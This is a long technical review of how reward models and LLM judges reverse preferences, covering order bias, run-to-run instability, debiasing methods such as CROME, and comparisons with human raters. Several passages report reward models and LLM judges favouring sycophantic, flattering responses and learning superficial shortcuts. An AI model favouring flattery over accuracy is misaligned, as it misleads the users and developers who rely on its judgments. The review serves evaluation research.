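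The timing of the sensitivity measurements affects accuracy. When Liu and colleagues calculated each pair's sensitivity only once, before training, the smaller model's hard accuracy was 38.5%, worse than the 41.3% from ordinary training. They suggest that an untrained model has not yet developed the shortcuts the method is meant to detect.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add new training pairs instead. Their method, CROME, uses two kinds:

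- **Causal pairs** contain a response and a rewrite that improves or worsens one attribute that should matter, such as factual accuracy. The better version gets the preferred label.
- **Neutral pairs** contain two responses placed under an unrelated question. Since neither answers it, the label is a tie.

For a neutral pair whose scores differ by Δ, the loss is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]. The loss is smallest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. The method works without a list of irrelevant attributes, because any difference in length, tone or formatting between the two responses is irrelevant to a question that neither answers.

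With a 9-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model, CROME raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%, which cut errors by about 30%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, reached 83.5%. Most of CROME's advantage over RRM came from safety items, where it scored 84.1% to RRM's 73.1%. On the harder chat items, CROME scored 65.8%, below RRM's 69.2%.

Srivastava and colleagues also rebuilt reWordBench, which was unreleased at the time, and tested a version of CROME that compares two responses directly. CROME outperformed the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Its accuracy was 19.8% lower on the altered items than on RewardBench, while RRM's was 21.5% lower. These drops are similar, so much of CROME's advantage on the altered items probably comes from better ranking in general.

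A reward model can also be corrected after training. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates the model's internal state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A small added layer learns to use these features to adjust the score. For the three models in the table above, this method restored between 21% and 65% of the harmlessness rankings that paraphrasing had reversed, but it also made between 6% and 15% of the correct rankings of unedited pairs incorrect.

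### Could this training also remove required reversals?

Like corrections for length bias, training against unwanted reversals could remove preferences that the prompt calls for. The size of this risk depends on which attributes the training treats as irrelevant.

DynaCF's rules remove bullet points whether or not the user asked for them. If a prompt requests a list and raters choose the response that provides one, removing the bullets should reduce that response's margin over the other, because it no longer does what the user wanted. DynaCF would treat the large margin shift as a sign of a shortcut and could cut the pair's weight to a tenth. The model would then learn less from the examples that show when formatting matters.

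The penalty on paraphrases carries a similar risk if the paraphrases change an attribute that some users care about. For example, if a language model paraphrases formal text into casual text, the reward model is trained to score both versions equally, even when the prompt asks for formal writing.

CROME's neutral pairs seem safer because they train the model to be indifferent only when neither response answers the question. The model can still learn to prefer a brief answer when the user asks a relevant question and wants a brief reply. Srivastava and colleagues also tried neutral pairs that keep the original question and label two responses with nearly the same content as a tie. These would include pairs where the user's request makes style important. The pairs with the original question gave the best results on reWordBench, while those with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench.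 A developer who chose between them using only a test of unwanted reversals, such as reWordBench, would therefore pick the version more likely to weaken the reversals that context requires.

The main experiments on DynaCF and CROME don't test for reversals by scoring the same two responses under prompts that call for opposite choices. The closest evidence concerns refusals. When Srivastava and colleagues used CROME to select from several responses, it chose fewer harmful answers than the other reward models did, with a similar refusal rate on harmless prompts. A general shift towards refusing would have raised that rate too, so the model's preference about refusals seems to depend on the prompt. This doesn't show that preferences about length, tone or formatting also depend on it.

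RMGAP's items could test those preferences directly. A tester would score the items with the reward model before and after the training, each time subtracting the share of wrong reversals from the share of correct ones. If that difference fell while accuracy on reWordBench rose, the training would have made the model less sensitive to what users ask for as well as to irrelevant changes.

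## How often do LLM judges reverse, and what causes it?

Published flip rates for LLM judges range from about 9% to 79%, depending on what the experimenter changed and whether the judge scored responses one at a time or compared them. Most of these figures count any change of verdict, so they don't show how often the preference over an attribute reverses. A verdict can also change by chance or because the written instructions changed. In pairwise judging, it can also depend on the other response and the order of the two.

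### Swapping the order of two responses

The highest flip rates come from showing a judge the same two responses in the opposite order. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download, compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts in both orders. Judges changed their choice of winner when the order changed for 55.4% of pairs. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma 2, 53.4% for Yi 1.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1 and 42.1% for Qwen 2.5.

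A judge that was merely undecided between two answers would also contradict itself sometimes. Suppose it picks answer X with probability p in either order, and its two verdicts are independent. It then picks different winners with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The average over many pairs therefore can't exceed 50% either, so a higher rate means that the order affects the verdicts. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer with probability q would pick different winners with probability q² + (1 − q)². To match Gemma's rate, q would have to be about 88%.

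This argument is much stronger for Gemma than for the panel as a whole. Without Gemma, the average rate is 47.6%, below the 50% limit. Yi's rate would be about 2.3 standard errors above 50% if its 1,164 pairs were independent, but each prompt contributes six pairs, so the evidence is probably weaker. Rates below 50% don't rule out an order effect in Llama and Qwen, because either noise or a mild position bias can produce them. The limit also assumes only two possible verdicts. If a tester counts a tie in one order and a win in the other as a flip, independent verdicts can disagree up to two-thirds of the time.

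The order of two answers can change which one wins without changing the judge's preference about content. Let d be the judge's preference for the hedged version of an answer, in log-odds, and let k be a fixed bonus for coming first. The log-odds of picking the hedged version are d + k when it comes first and d − k when it comes second. If k is larger than the absolute value of d, whichever version comes first is more likely to win, even though d stays the same. The table shows how often this judge would pick the hedged version if k is 2 (close to Gemma's 88%) and d is −1 for correct answers and +1 for wrong ones.

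| | Hedged version first | Hedged version second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 73% | 5% | 39% |
| Wrong answer | 95% | 27% | 61% |

This judge's preference over hedging reverses with correctness, but a tester who used only one order would miss it. The hedged version wins in both rows when it comes first and loses in both when it comes second, so the reversal shows only in the average over the two orders. A tester can also create a false reversal by changing the order with the context. If the judge had no preference about hedging, but the tester showed the hedged version first for wrong answers and second for correct ones, the hedged version would win 88% of the time for wrong answers and 12% for correct ones.

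Awuni and colleagues dealt with the problem by giving each answer half a win when the two orders produced different winners. This cancels a pure position bias, but it also discards preferences that are weaker than the bias. If the judge in the table always returned its more probable verdict, it would pick the first answer in all four cells. Both rows would count as ties, and the reversal would not appear in the results.

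The same loss may have affected the study's main result, which is how much more a judge favors answers from its own model family than other judges do. The difference was 6.7 percentage points over all pairs and 21.1 points among pairs with the same winner in both orders. Some judges contributed many more of these consistent pairs than others, so Awuni and colleagues do not treat the larger figure as a corrected estimate.

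When a judge sees many responses at once, a fixed bonus for each position is too simple a model of how order affects its scores. In *PRISM*, Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026) had a judge called Jev score 16 summaries of each news article in a single prompt, using 32 different orders. Position alone explained only 2.7% of the variation that order caused. An interaction between order and summary explained 93%, meaning that a change of order helped some summaries and hurt others. Subtracting a standard amount for each position would have removed almost none of the effect. Averaging over eight orders worked much better, bringing the rankings as close to human experts' rankings as scoring each summary alone did.

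### Asking the same question again

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much judges' verdicts vary between runs. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the same two responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that task. On a task with that rate, two randomly chosen runs would disagree about 24% of the time.

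Individual tasks also vary widely around the average. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on eight tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. But each judge also had eight tasks where more than 20% of its verdicts differed from its most common one. The figure reached 56% on one task, which is possible only because the judges could also declare a tie.

Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses from run to run, so these flips are not purely random. A judge with a strong position bias and no randomness would also have produced many minority verdicts. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the judge nearly always generates its most probable text, reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. In a smaller test on ten tasks, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases.

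In pointwise scoring of the same responses, the average gap was only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge scored one set of responses significantly higher than the other. Yagubyan chose pairs of good responses, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the test shows how judges behave on close calls. On such pairs, a judge can pick a winner in a single pairwise comparison even when repeated scoring shows little difference.

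Repeating the comparison and taking the majority verdict makes the result more stable. On average, the majority verdict from 11 runs had a 95% probability of matching the majority from all 50, and 15 runs were enough for the less stable tasks. The simulation slightly overstates this agreement because it drew the smaller sets from the same 50 runs.

### Why pairwise verdicts flip more often

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of judging directly. The judges were four open-weight models, one small and one large from each of the Llama and Qwen families. Each judge first compared two existing responses to a question from MT-Bench. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and the judge compared the pair again. In pairwise judging, the judge saw the two responses in both orders, and the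 researchers combined the results. In pointwise judging, it scored each response from 1 to 7, and the higher score won.

| Judge | Pairwise flips | Pointwise flips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 32.3% | 8.9% |

The table averages over the three added features, which had nearly equal effects. Overall, the rewritten response overtook the other response in about 35% of pairwise comparisons and 9% of pointwise ones. The larger judges reversed no less often than the smaller ones.

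As with reward models, a judge that gives the added feature the same bonus in every context could produce these flips without any reversal. The 35% also depends partly on how close the original pairs were. Testing a neutral paraphrase of each losing response would have shown how many flips come from rewriting alone.

The low pointwise rate partly reflects ties. Tripathi and colleagues counted a flip only if the judge now preferred the rewritten response, so a response that rose from losing to a tie didn't count. Ties can be common in pointwise scoring. In a second experiment, they asked judges to assess only whether responses followed formatting instructions, using pairs that followed them equally well. The pointwise scores tied in 85% to 93% of pairs, while the pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%. The ties were correct in this experiment, but a judge that gave every response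 the same score would also have been correct on every pair, and it would never have flipped.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows the harm such ties can do. GPT-5 scored responses to Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. The experiment compared these scores with GPT-5's pairwise verdicts on the same 7,000 pairs, checking both against a stored reference score for each response.

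| | Ties | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Pairwise | 3.9% | 61.2% |

The last column is 0% for a judge that chooses at random and 100% for one that always picks the response with the higher reference score. The pointwise scores tied in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. GPT-5 could detect differences in many of these pairs when it compared the responses directly, naming a winner in 97.9% of them with an accuracy of 78.5%. Over the whole set, accuracy rose with the size of the difference, from 66.3% for the smallest gaps to 94.1% for the largest. The gains in the table are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response. Landesberg also found that pairwise judging did not always help when the task was to choose among four responses with a limited number of calls.

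Pairwise judging can be both less stable and more informative than scoring answers separately. Suppose a judge's underlying assessments of two answers are 7.2 and 7.4. If it scores in whole numbers, both get a 7, but if it compares them, the second wins. The comparison recovers a real difference in quality if the extra 0.2 comes from a better explanation, but turns a slight bias into a clear verdict if it comes from a confident tone. If the difference comes from chance, the next run may go the other way. Most of the tied pairs in Landesberg's data differed in reference score, so naming a winner usually helped. Yagubyan's pairs were close in quality, and Tripathi and colleagues had rewritten responses in a particular style, so the choice of winner often reflected something other than quality.

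If this explanation is right, pairwise judging should lose much of its advantage when pointwise scores are finer. One experiment in *PRISM* fits that prediction. Jev returns a probability for each of five score levels, and the probability-weighted average of the levels is a score with decimals. When Yamamoto and Kuroki ranked summaries by these scores, the rankings agreed with experts' rankings better than pairwise rankings did, even when the pairwise results were averaged over both orders. The judges, tasks and standards differ across these studies, though, so the explanation still needs a direct test. An experimenter could vary the quality and tone of responses independently, and have one judge assess the same responses both pairwise and pointwise.

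### Telling a judge to ignore citations

Instructions are part of the context, and testers often change them, usually to remove a bias. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, took answers to HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, and added source labels or blocks of evidence without changing the substance, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-5.5 picked the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47.2% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. The judges could declare a tie, so the last two figures don't indicate indifference. Length did not explain the preference, since source labels alone had one of the strongest effects and extra text of similar length did not.

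In two further sets of pairs, the answer without citations was better. In the first set, the answer without citations was slightly more specific, a difference so small that human readers mostly called the pair a tie. GPT-5.5 picked the answer with citations in 50.5% of these cases. In the second set, the answer with citations left out a necessary step in its evidence. Human readers nearly always preferred the complete answer, and GPT-5.5 preferred it in 100% of cases.

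A fixed bonus for citations would produce this pattern. It would decide most comparisons between equivalent answers, about half of those with a slight difference in quality, and none of those with a clear difference. These results can therefore be explained without a reversal in GPT-5.5's preference about citations or quality.

Zhao and colleagues then gave the judges increasingly strict instructions to disregard citations. In the set with slight differences, the share of verdicts for the weaker answer with citations fell from 50.5% to 0%. The judges became indifferent, as intended, but the instructions also affected comparisons they shouldn't have. When told to put correctness first, Claude chose the complete answer over the one with the missing step only 71.5% of the time, and DeepSeek 79.0%. Nearly all their other verdicts were ties. The strictest instruction, which required ties, reduced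 the rate to 11–15% for these two judges and to 2% for GPT-5.5. Zhao and colleagues treat it as a stress test and don't recommend it.

A tester who compared verdicts with and without such an instruction would see many change, but almost all from a win to a tie. It would be a mistake to count these changes as reversals or to conclude that the instruction had removed only a bias.

A two-call method avoided most of the loss. In the first call, the judge strips out the citations and records the points that bear on quality, such as missing evidence. In the second, it compares the two records. With this method, the three commercial judges picked the complete answer in 97% to 100% of cases, at five to six times the cost of a single call. Whether a preference for citations is a fault depends on the task, since a user who needs to check the sources has a good reason to prefer an answer that names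 them.

### Interactions between instructions and between attributes

Testing for reversals requires crossing two factors, which few studies of judges do. Yamamoto and Kuroki did so by telling a judge to give an attribute more or less weight than usual and measuring how its score for the same text changed. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a one-line summary of a news article 6 out of 10. The score fell to 5 when the prompt put more weight on coverage of the article's important content, and rose to 7 when it put less.

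They then gave Jev instructions about two attributes at once, using all 15 pairs from a list of six: length, concrete detail, reuse of the source's wording, repetition, formality and hedging. Let s₊₋ be the score when the prompt asks for more weight on the first attribute and less on the second, and define the other three scores in the same way. The main effect of the first instruction, M, and the interaction, I, are

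M = (s₊₊ + s₊₋ − s₋₊ − s₋₋) / 4

I = (s₊₊ − s₊₋ − s₋₊ + s₋₋) / 4

Changing the first instruction from "less" to "more" raises the score by 2(M + I) if the second instruction asks for more weight, and by 2(M − I) if it asks for less, where M is the first instruction's main effect and I is its interaction with the second. The effect reverses only if I is larger in size than M. The typical interaction was 0.30 times the typical main effect with mild wording and 0.34 times with standard wording. At a ratio of 0.34, the first instruction's effect is about twice as large under one version of the second instruction as under the other, but in the same direction. These ratios pool many summaries and pairs of attributes, so some individual effects could still have reversed.

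This experiment doesn't show how attributes of the summaries interact, because the summaries never changed. But it does matter to anyone who writes instructions for judges. These instructions often contain several requests, such as to disregard both length and order, and the effect of one request may depend on the others. A tester therefore can't assume that requests checked separately will work the same way together.

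Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, built 10,800 profiles of freelance software developers for an LLM to judge, combining every value of attributes such as skills, experience, daily rate, reputation, education and kind of name. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model now several generations old, scored from 0 to 10 how well each profile fit each of 16 project descriptions. It scored each of the 172,800 pairings three times.

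A model that added up the effects of the attributes explained 90% of the variation in scores, and a more flexible model that allowed interactions explained 93%. Too little experience had by far the largest effect, lowering the score by 2.25 points. Names had almost no effect on average. For example, an Arabic man's name raised the score by 0.001 points compared with a European man's name.

That average appears to obscure a reversal. When everything else matched the project, an Arabic name lowered the score by 0.026 points. But the penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller for candidates with Arabic names. Among candidates whose only shortcoming was too little experience, an Arabic name therefore raised the score by 0.071 − 0.026 = 0.045 points. The project descriptions contain no reason for this change, so it would be an unwanted reversal. The increase is also tiny, one-fiftieth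 of the penalty for too little experience, and would fall below most minimum margins. Confirming the reversal would require testing whether the sum of the two coefficients differs from zero.

The effect of education weakened without reversing. Having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered a candidate's score by about 0.10 points when everything else matched, and by about 0.03 when experience was too low. The 90% figure would be about the same with or without the reversal over names, because names have such small effects that they add almost nothing to the variation in scores. A good fit from an additive model is therefore weak evidence that no preference reverses.

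The effects also changed when Gemini ranked three candidates together in a preliminary test instead of scoring them one at a time. Skills became the most important attribute by a wide margin, names and education gained influence, and experience and reputation lost influence. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that minor attributes help separate similar candidates when the judge has to rank them. A reversal that is negligible in pointwise scores could therefore matter more in comparisons.

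### A protocol for testing a judge

The following procedure combines precautions from these studies. It uses two-by-two sets, with hedging and correctness as the example.

1. **Fix the instructions.** The tester writes one set of instructions that doesn't mention hedging, and a second set that means the same. Each set accounts for half of the calls. A result that appears under only one wording is too fragile to report as a reversal.
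2. **Balance the order.** For the correct answers and then for the wrong ones, the judge compares the hedged and unhedged versions six times in each order. The total of 12 runs is close to the 11 that Yagubyan found sufficient, and an even number allows both orders to appear equally often. The temperature should be above zero, because identical verdicts would hide how strong each preference is.
3. **Separate preference from position.** Let h₁ be the hedged version's win rate when it comes first and h₂ its win rate when it comes second, with a tie as half a win. The preference is (h₁ + h₂)/2, which is above 50% if the judge favors hedging. The position effect is (h₁ − h₂)/2. If the judge's token probabilities are available, averaging the log-odds of the two orders is better, because it keeps preferences that are weaker than the position bias.
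4. **Score each response alone.** The judge scores all four responses 12 times each, and the tester averages the scores. Weighting each possible score by its probability reduces the number of ties.
5. **Test across prompts.** The tester repeats these steps for every prompt, measures how often the preference changes when the context stays the same, and applies a test for a change of sign, with standard errors clustered by prompt.

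The two formats may give different results, which the tester can interpret as follows.

| Preference in comparisons | Difference in separate scores | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses | Reverses | The judge's preference reverses in both formats |
| Reverses | Close to zero in one or both contexts | It reverses in comparisons, but the scores are too coarse or the preference too weak to confirm it |
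| Reverses | Same clear direction in both contexts | It reverses only in comparisons |
| Same clear direction in both contexts | Reverses | It reverses only in separate scores |

A reversal in only one format matters to a developer who uses the judge in that format, but it does not establish a general property of the judge. A reversal in one judge also does not imply the same in another. Yagubyan's two judges came from the same company, yet their majority verdicts agreed on only 76% of tasks.

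For each prompt, the procedure takes 24 comparisons and 48 separate scores, which comes to 3,600 calls for 50 prompts. A tester who can't make that many calls should reduce the number of runs before the number of prompts, but even the smallest version needs one run in each order.

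## Do the reversals match those of human raters?

A reward model is trained on raters' choices, so a reversal in its preference is faithful only if the raters' preference reverses too. If raters prefer hedged answers to medical questions and plain answers to cooking questions, the model should do the same, and a model that prefers plain answers for both has missed a reversal. If raters prefer plain answers for both, a model that reverses has made an error. A tester has to measure what raters choose to tell these cases apart.

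A reward model's reversal can match that of its raters and still be unwanted, because raters may choose badly. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, trained a reward model on votes from LMArena (a newer name for Chatbot Arena), where users tend to vote against refusals. The model copied this preference, and as a result its accuracy on the safety items of RewardBench 2 was only 8.9%, when guessing would give 25%. The researchers then swapped the labels on the 1,000 training pairs in which one response most clearly refused an unsafe request, and accuracy rose to 46.2%.

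### What raters prefer in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues' method finds the attributes that distinguish paired responses, without using a predefined list. It works on one dataset at a time.

1. An embedding model, which represents a text's meaning numerically, converts each response into 1,536 numbers. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's describes how the two differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are nonzero for a typical pair. A positive value means that response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that response B does.
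3. A language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". Another language model applies this description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these answers correlate significantly with its values.
4. A regression estimates how each remaining feature relates to the raters' choices.

The regression is

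P(raters choose A) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. Because the formula includes length, β describes the feature's association with choices between responses of equal length. Movva and colleagues also report this association as a change in win rate, from pairs in which the rival has more of the feature to pairs in which the response itself does. Refusing a request on LMArena changes the win rate by −31 percentage points. At equal length, a response that refuses therefore beats one that doesn't only about a third of the time.

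On average, the features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a reward model did on the same choices. The proportion was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, so the features miss much of what HH-RLHF's annotators wanted.

Many human preferences reverse from one dataset to another. Informal language raises the win rate by 7 points on Reddit, where upvotes serve as choices. In PRISM, whose annotators discussed contentious topics with chatbots, a neutral and formal tone raises the win rate by 9 points. HH-RLHF annotators dislike responses that engage with violent or illegal requests rather than refuse (−14 points), whereas LMArena users dislike refusals.

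Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so features with similar descriptions may measure slightly different things in different datasets. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model label 10,000 pairs from each for the same features. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, but PRISM's annotators disliked it more than any other feature.

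### Why a change of sign between datasets is not yet a reversal

These estimates are correlations. Movva and colleagues control for length but not for everything else that accompanies a feature, so raters may prefer informal comments because they are funny or personal rather than because they are informal.

The raters, prompts and responses also differ between datasets. Reddit's responses are people's comments on posts, while PRISM's come from 21 language models. The same person might enjoy a joke about a broken dishwasher and dislike one about abortion, which would be a reversal caused by the prompt. Or Reddit users and PRISM annotators might have different tastes that don't change with the prompt. The datasets don't show which explanation is right, because they don't include the same people judging both kinds of response.

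The two results on refusals have the same problem. The clearest refusals on LMArena mostly concern sexual or otherwise toxic fiction, while the HH-RLHF feature concerns violent and illegal requests. A person could consistently want a chatbot to write the fiction and refuse the violent and illegal requests.

The prompt can strongly affect whether annotators favor or penalize an attribute, even within one dataset. In Community Alignment, whose annotators compared replies that expressed different values, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers a reply's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability was usually irrelevant, as in a reply to someone who wanted help building a website. Annotators might well prefer the same content in a reply about eco-friendly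 holidays.

Community Alignment also identifies its annotators, so they can be compared with each other. Movva and colleagues estimated a separate β for each annotator's preference for paragraphs over lists. The estimates suggest a normal distribution with a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42, so most annotators prefer lists, but about 18% have a β above zero and prefer paragraphs. This disagreement between annotators doesn't show that any one annotator's preference changes with the context.

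### How pooling raters can create a reversal

Training usually combines the choices of people who disagree. Suppose half the raters prefer casual replies and half prefer formal ones, and each rater chooses their preferred style 80% of the time, whatever the prompt. The result of training depends on which raters label which prompts.

| Who labels the prompts | Casual reply wins, slang prompts | Casual reply wins, formal prompts | Margins the model learns |
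|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups label both kinds equally | 50% | 50% | 0 and 0 |
| Each group makes 90% of the choices on prompts in its own style | 74% | 26% | +1.05 and −1.05 |

In the first row, the model learns no preference, although every rater has one. If the casual group grew to 70% of raters, casual replies would win 62% of the time, and the model would learn a margin of about 0.5, a weaker version of that group's preference.

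In the second row, the casual group makes 90% of the choices on slang prompts, so casual replies win 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of the time. The model learns to prefer casual replies when the prompt uses slang and formal replies when the prompt is formal, even though no rater's preference reverses with the prompt.

Different raters could easily end up judging different contexts when raters write their own prompts, or when a developer mixes datasets with different raters. A Reddit post looks different from a question to a chatbot, so a model could learn a separate preference about jokes for each. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences in such a mixture may cancel out or affect the trained model in unexpected ways.

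The learned reversal may still be useful. If people who write in slang usually want casual replies, the model will often predict a new user's preference correctly, though it will be wrong about someone who writes in slang and prefers formal replies. A tester can show where the reversal comes from by assigning prompts to raters at random. Raters would then choose casual replies 50% of the time for both kinds of prompt, while the model's preference would still reverse.

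Averaging can also hide disagreement from the model's users. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that LLM judges picked a winner about as often when human raters disagreed as when they largely agreed. A judge's clear choice of one response is therefore poor evidence that people prefer the same one.

### Models and people on the same pairs

Having models and people judge the same responses removes many of these differences. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE's double rewrites to build 100 pairs of responses for each of five attributes. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The researchers recruited raters online for four attributes but judged vagueness themselves, because the questions for that attribute required knowledge of language-processing research. They then compared the human preferences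 with those of four reward models and three LLM judges.

The first two columns of numbers below show how often people and reward models preferred the version with more of the attribute. The last two show the percentage-point changes after a proposed correction to the reward models.

| Attribute | People | Reward models | Change in models' preference | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
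| Structure (such as lists) | about the same as models | 89.5% | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly below people | −7.9 | +3.8 |
| Vagueness | much lower than models | about 61% | −29.8 | −22.7 |

On average, people preferred the shorter version, while the reward models preferred the longer one. LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. The LLM judges also preferred the more sycophantic response, which agrees with or flatters the user, about 75% to 85% of the time.

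Similar averages don't mean that models and people make the same choices. Reward models preferred sycophantic responses nearly as often as people did, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. Perhaps both like agreement in some contexts and dislike it in others, but not in the same ones. Noise in the human choices could also explain much of the gap. On a measure that counts a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%, the raters scored 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. Three people choosing between the responses at random would average 75%. (Raters could also declare a tie, so this comparison is rough.)

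The jargon pairs show why controlled rewrites matter. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one response contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, raters chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. The raters and prompts differed here too, but jargon in ordinary answers may also come with expertise that people value. A reward model could learn from such data to score jargon higher, even if people dislike the jargon itself.

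To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the attribute, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the models further on these pairs with the original labels. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. Only the reductions in disagreement for jargon and vagueness were statistically significant. For structure, where the models already matched people's average preference, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, though this could be due to chance.

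The correction seems to have moved the models' average preference without teaching them when people make exceptions. If models chose jargon on 47.5% of pairs, people chose it on 20.9%, and the two sets of choices were unrelated, models and people would disagree on about 49% of pairs. Lowering the models' rate by 25.8 points would reduce this to about 34%, a drop of 15 points, which is close to the 17 that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured. The training pairs also present the attribute only as a flaw, so they contain no examples of contexts in which people want it.

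Other comparisons in which people and models judged the same pairs also find opposite average preferences. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, applied a version of Movva and colleagues' method to 27,734 pairs. Three LLM judges favored responses about concrete structures and measurable processes over responses that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, while people had the opposite preference. In a separate test on a Reddit forum about academic life, people preferred concise, informal replies and GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal ones. But GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of the pairs in the study's two forums, far below the 50% expected by chance, so that result needs checking.

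### Comparing reversals directly

To find out whether a reward model's preference reverses where people's preferences do, we need human choices on the same two-by-two sets that the model scores. Searches up to October 2026 found no published study that collected these choices to test a reward model for reversals.

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) has the closest design, crossing answer length with factual errors. GPT-4 wrote answers of about 50 and 100 words to 40 general questions, with errors ranging from none to several major ones. Crowd workers, experts and two LLM judges compared the answers, and Wu and Aji converted their choices into Elo ratings, on which a 100-point lead predicts a 64% win rate. The effect of length is the long answers' rating minus the short answers' rating.

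| Judge | Effect of length, correct answers | Effect of length, several major errors |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | +121 | +88 |
| Experts | +133 | +60 |
| GPT-4 | +386 | +151 |
| Claude-1 | +268 | +197 |

All four sets of judges preferred longer answers with or without major errors, but the preference was weaker with them. People and LLM judges therefore showed the same interaction between length and errors, and no reversal. The evidence is limited because the experts judged only 200 comparisons, and the rating for each kind of answer pools its comparisons with all the other kinds.

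People preferred longer answers in Wu and Aji's study but shorter ones in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that Bharadwaj and colleagues asked for longer text with nothing else changed, while Wu and Aji's 100-word answers had room for more information. A tester who compares human length preferences from one study with a model's from another could therefore find a mismatch caused only by how the responses were written.

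To compare the reward model with people directly, the tester would show raters the hedged and unhedged versions of each answer in random order. For each answer, some raters would see both versions with the correct city and others would see both with the wrong one, assigned at random so that differences between the groups couldn't create a reversal. Each rater should judge both contexts, but for different answers, because someone who saw all four versions of one answer might guess the purpose of the test. With enough choices per rater, the tester could then distinguish people whose preference reverses from people who merely disagree with each other.

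If people choose the hedged version 40% of the time in one context and 60% in the other, a tester needs about 200 votes in each context, each on a different prompt, for an 80% chance of detecting the reversal with Gail and Simon's test.

Comparing individual sets takes more votes per set. Suppose 70% of people prefer the unhedged version of a correct answer, and 70% prefer the hedged version of a wrong one. The majority of three raters will pick the more popular version 78% of the time in each context, but only 61% of the time in both. A model whose preference always reversed as most people's does would therefore appear to disagree with people on 39% of sets. The tester can estimate this limit on agreement by dividing the raters into two groups and measuring how often the groups' majorities match.

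Raters should also say which response is more accurate. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates how a judge perceives each attribute from how much weight the judge gives it. When two LLM judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of judgments about individual attributes, but on only 64.2% of those about factual accuracy. A reward model that doesn't reverse its preference where people do may therefore have missed factual errors, and more examples of hedging would not fix that.

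Existing votes could help a tester choose which contexts to examine. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reports separate regressions on the choices of people and four LLM judges across 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. The initial design allowed the effect of citations to vary with question type and subject, but the main results are averages. On average, people slightly preferred answers with fewer citations, and one judge, Skywork-Critic, had a much stronger preference for them. A tester could examine the effect for each question type and look for types where the sign changes for people but not for a judge.
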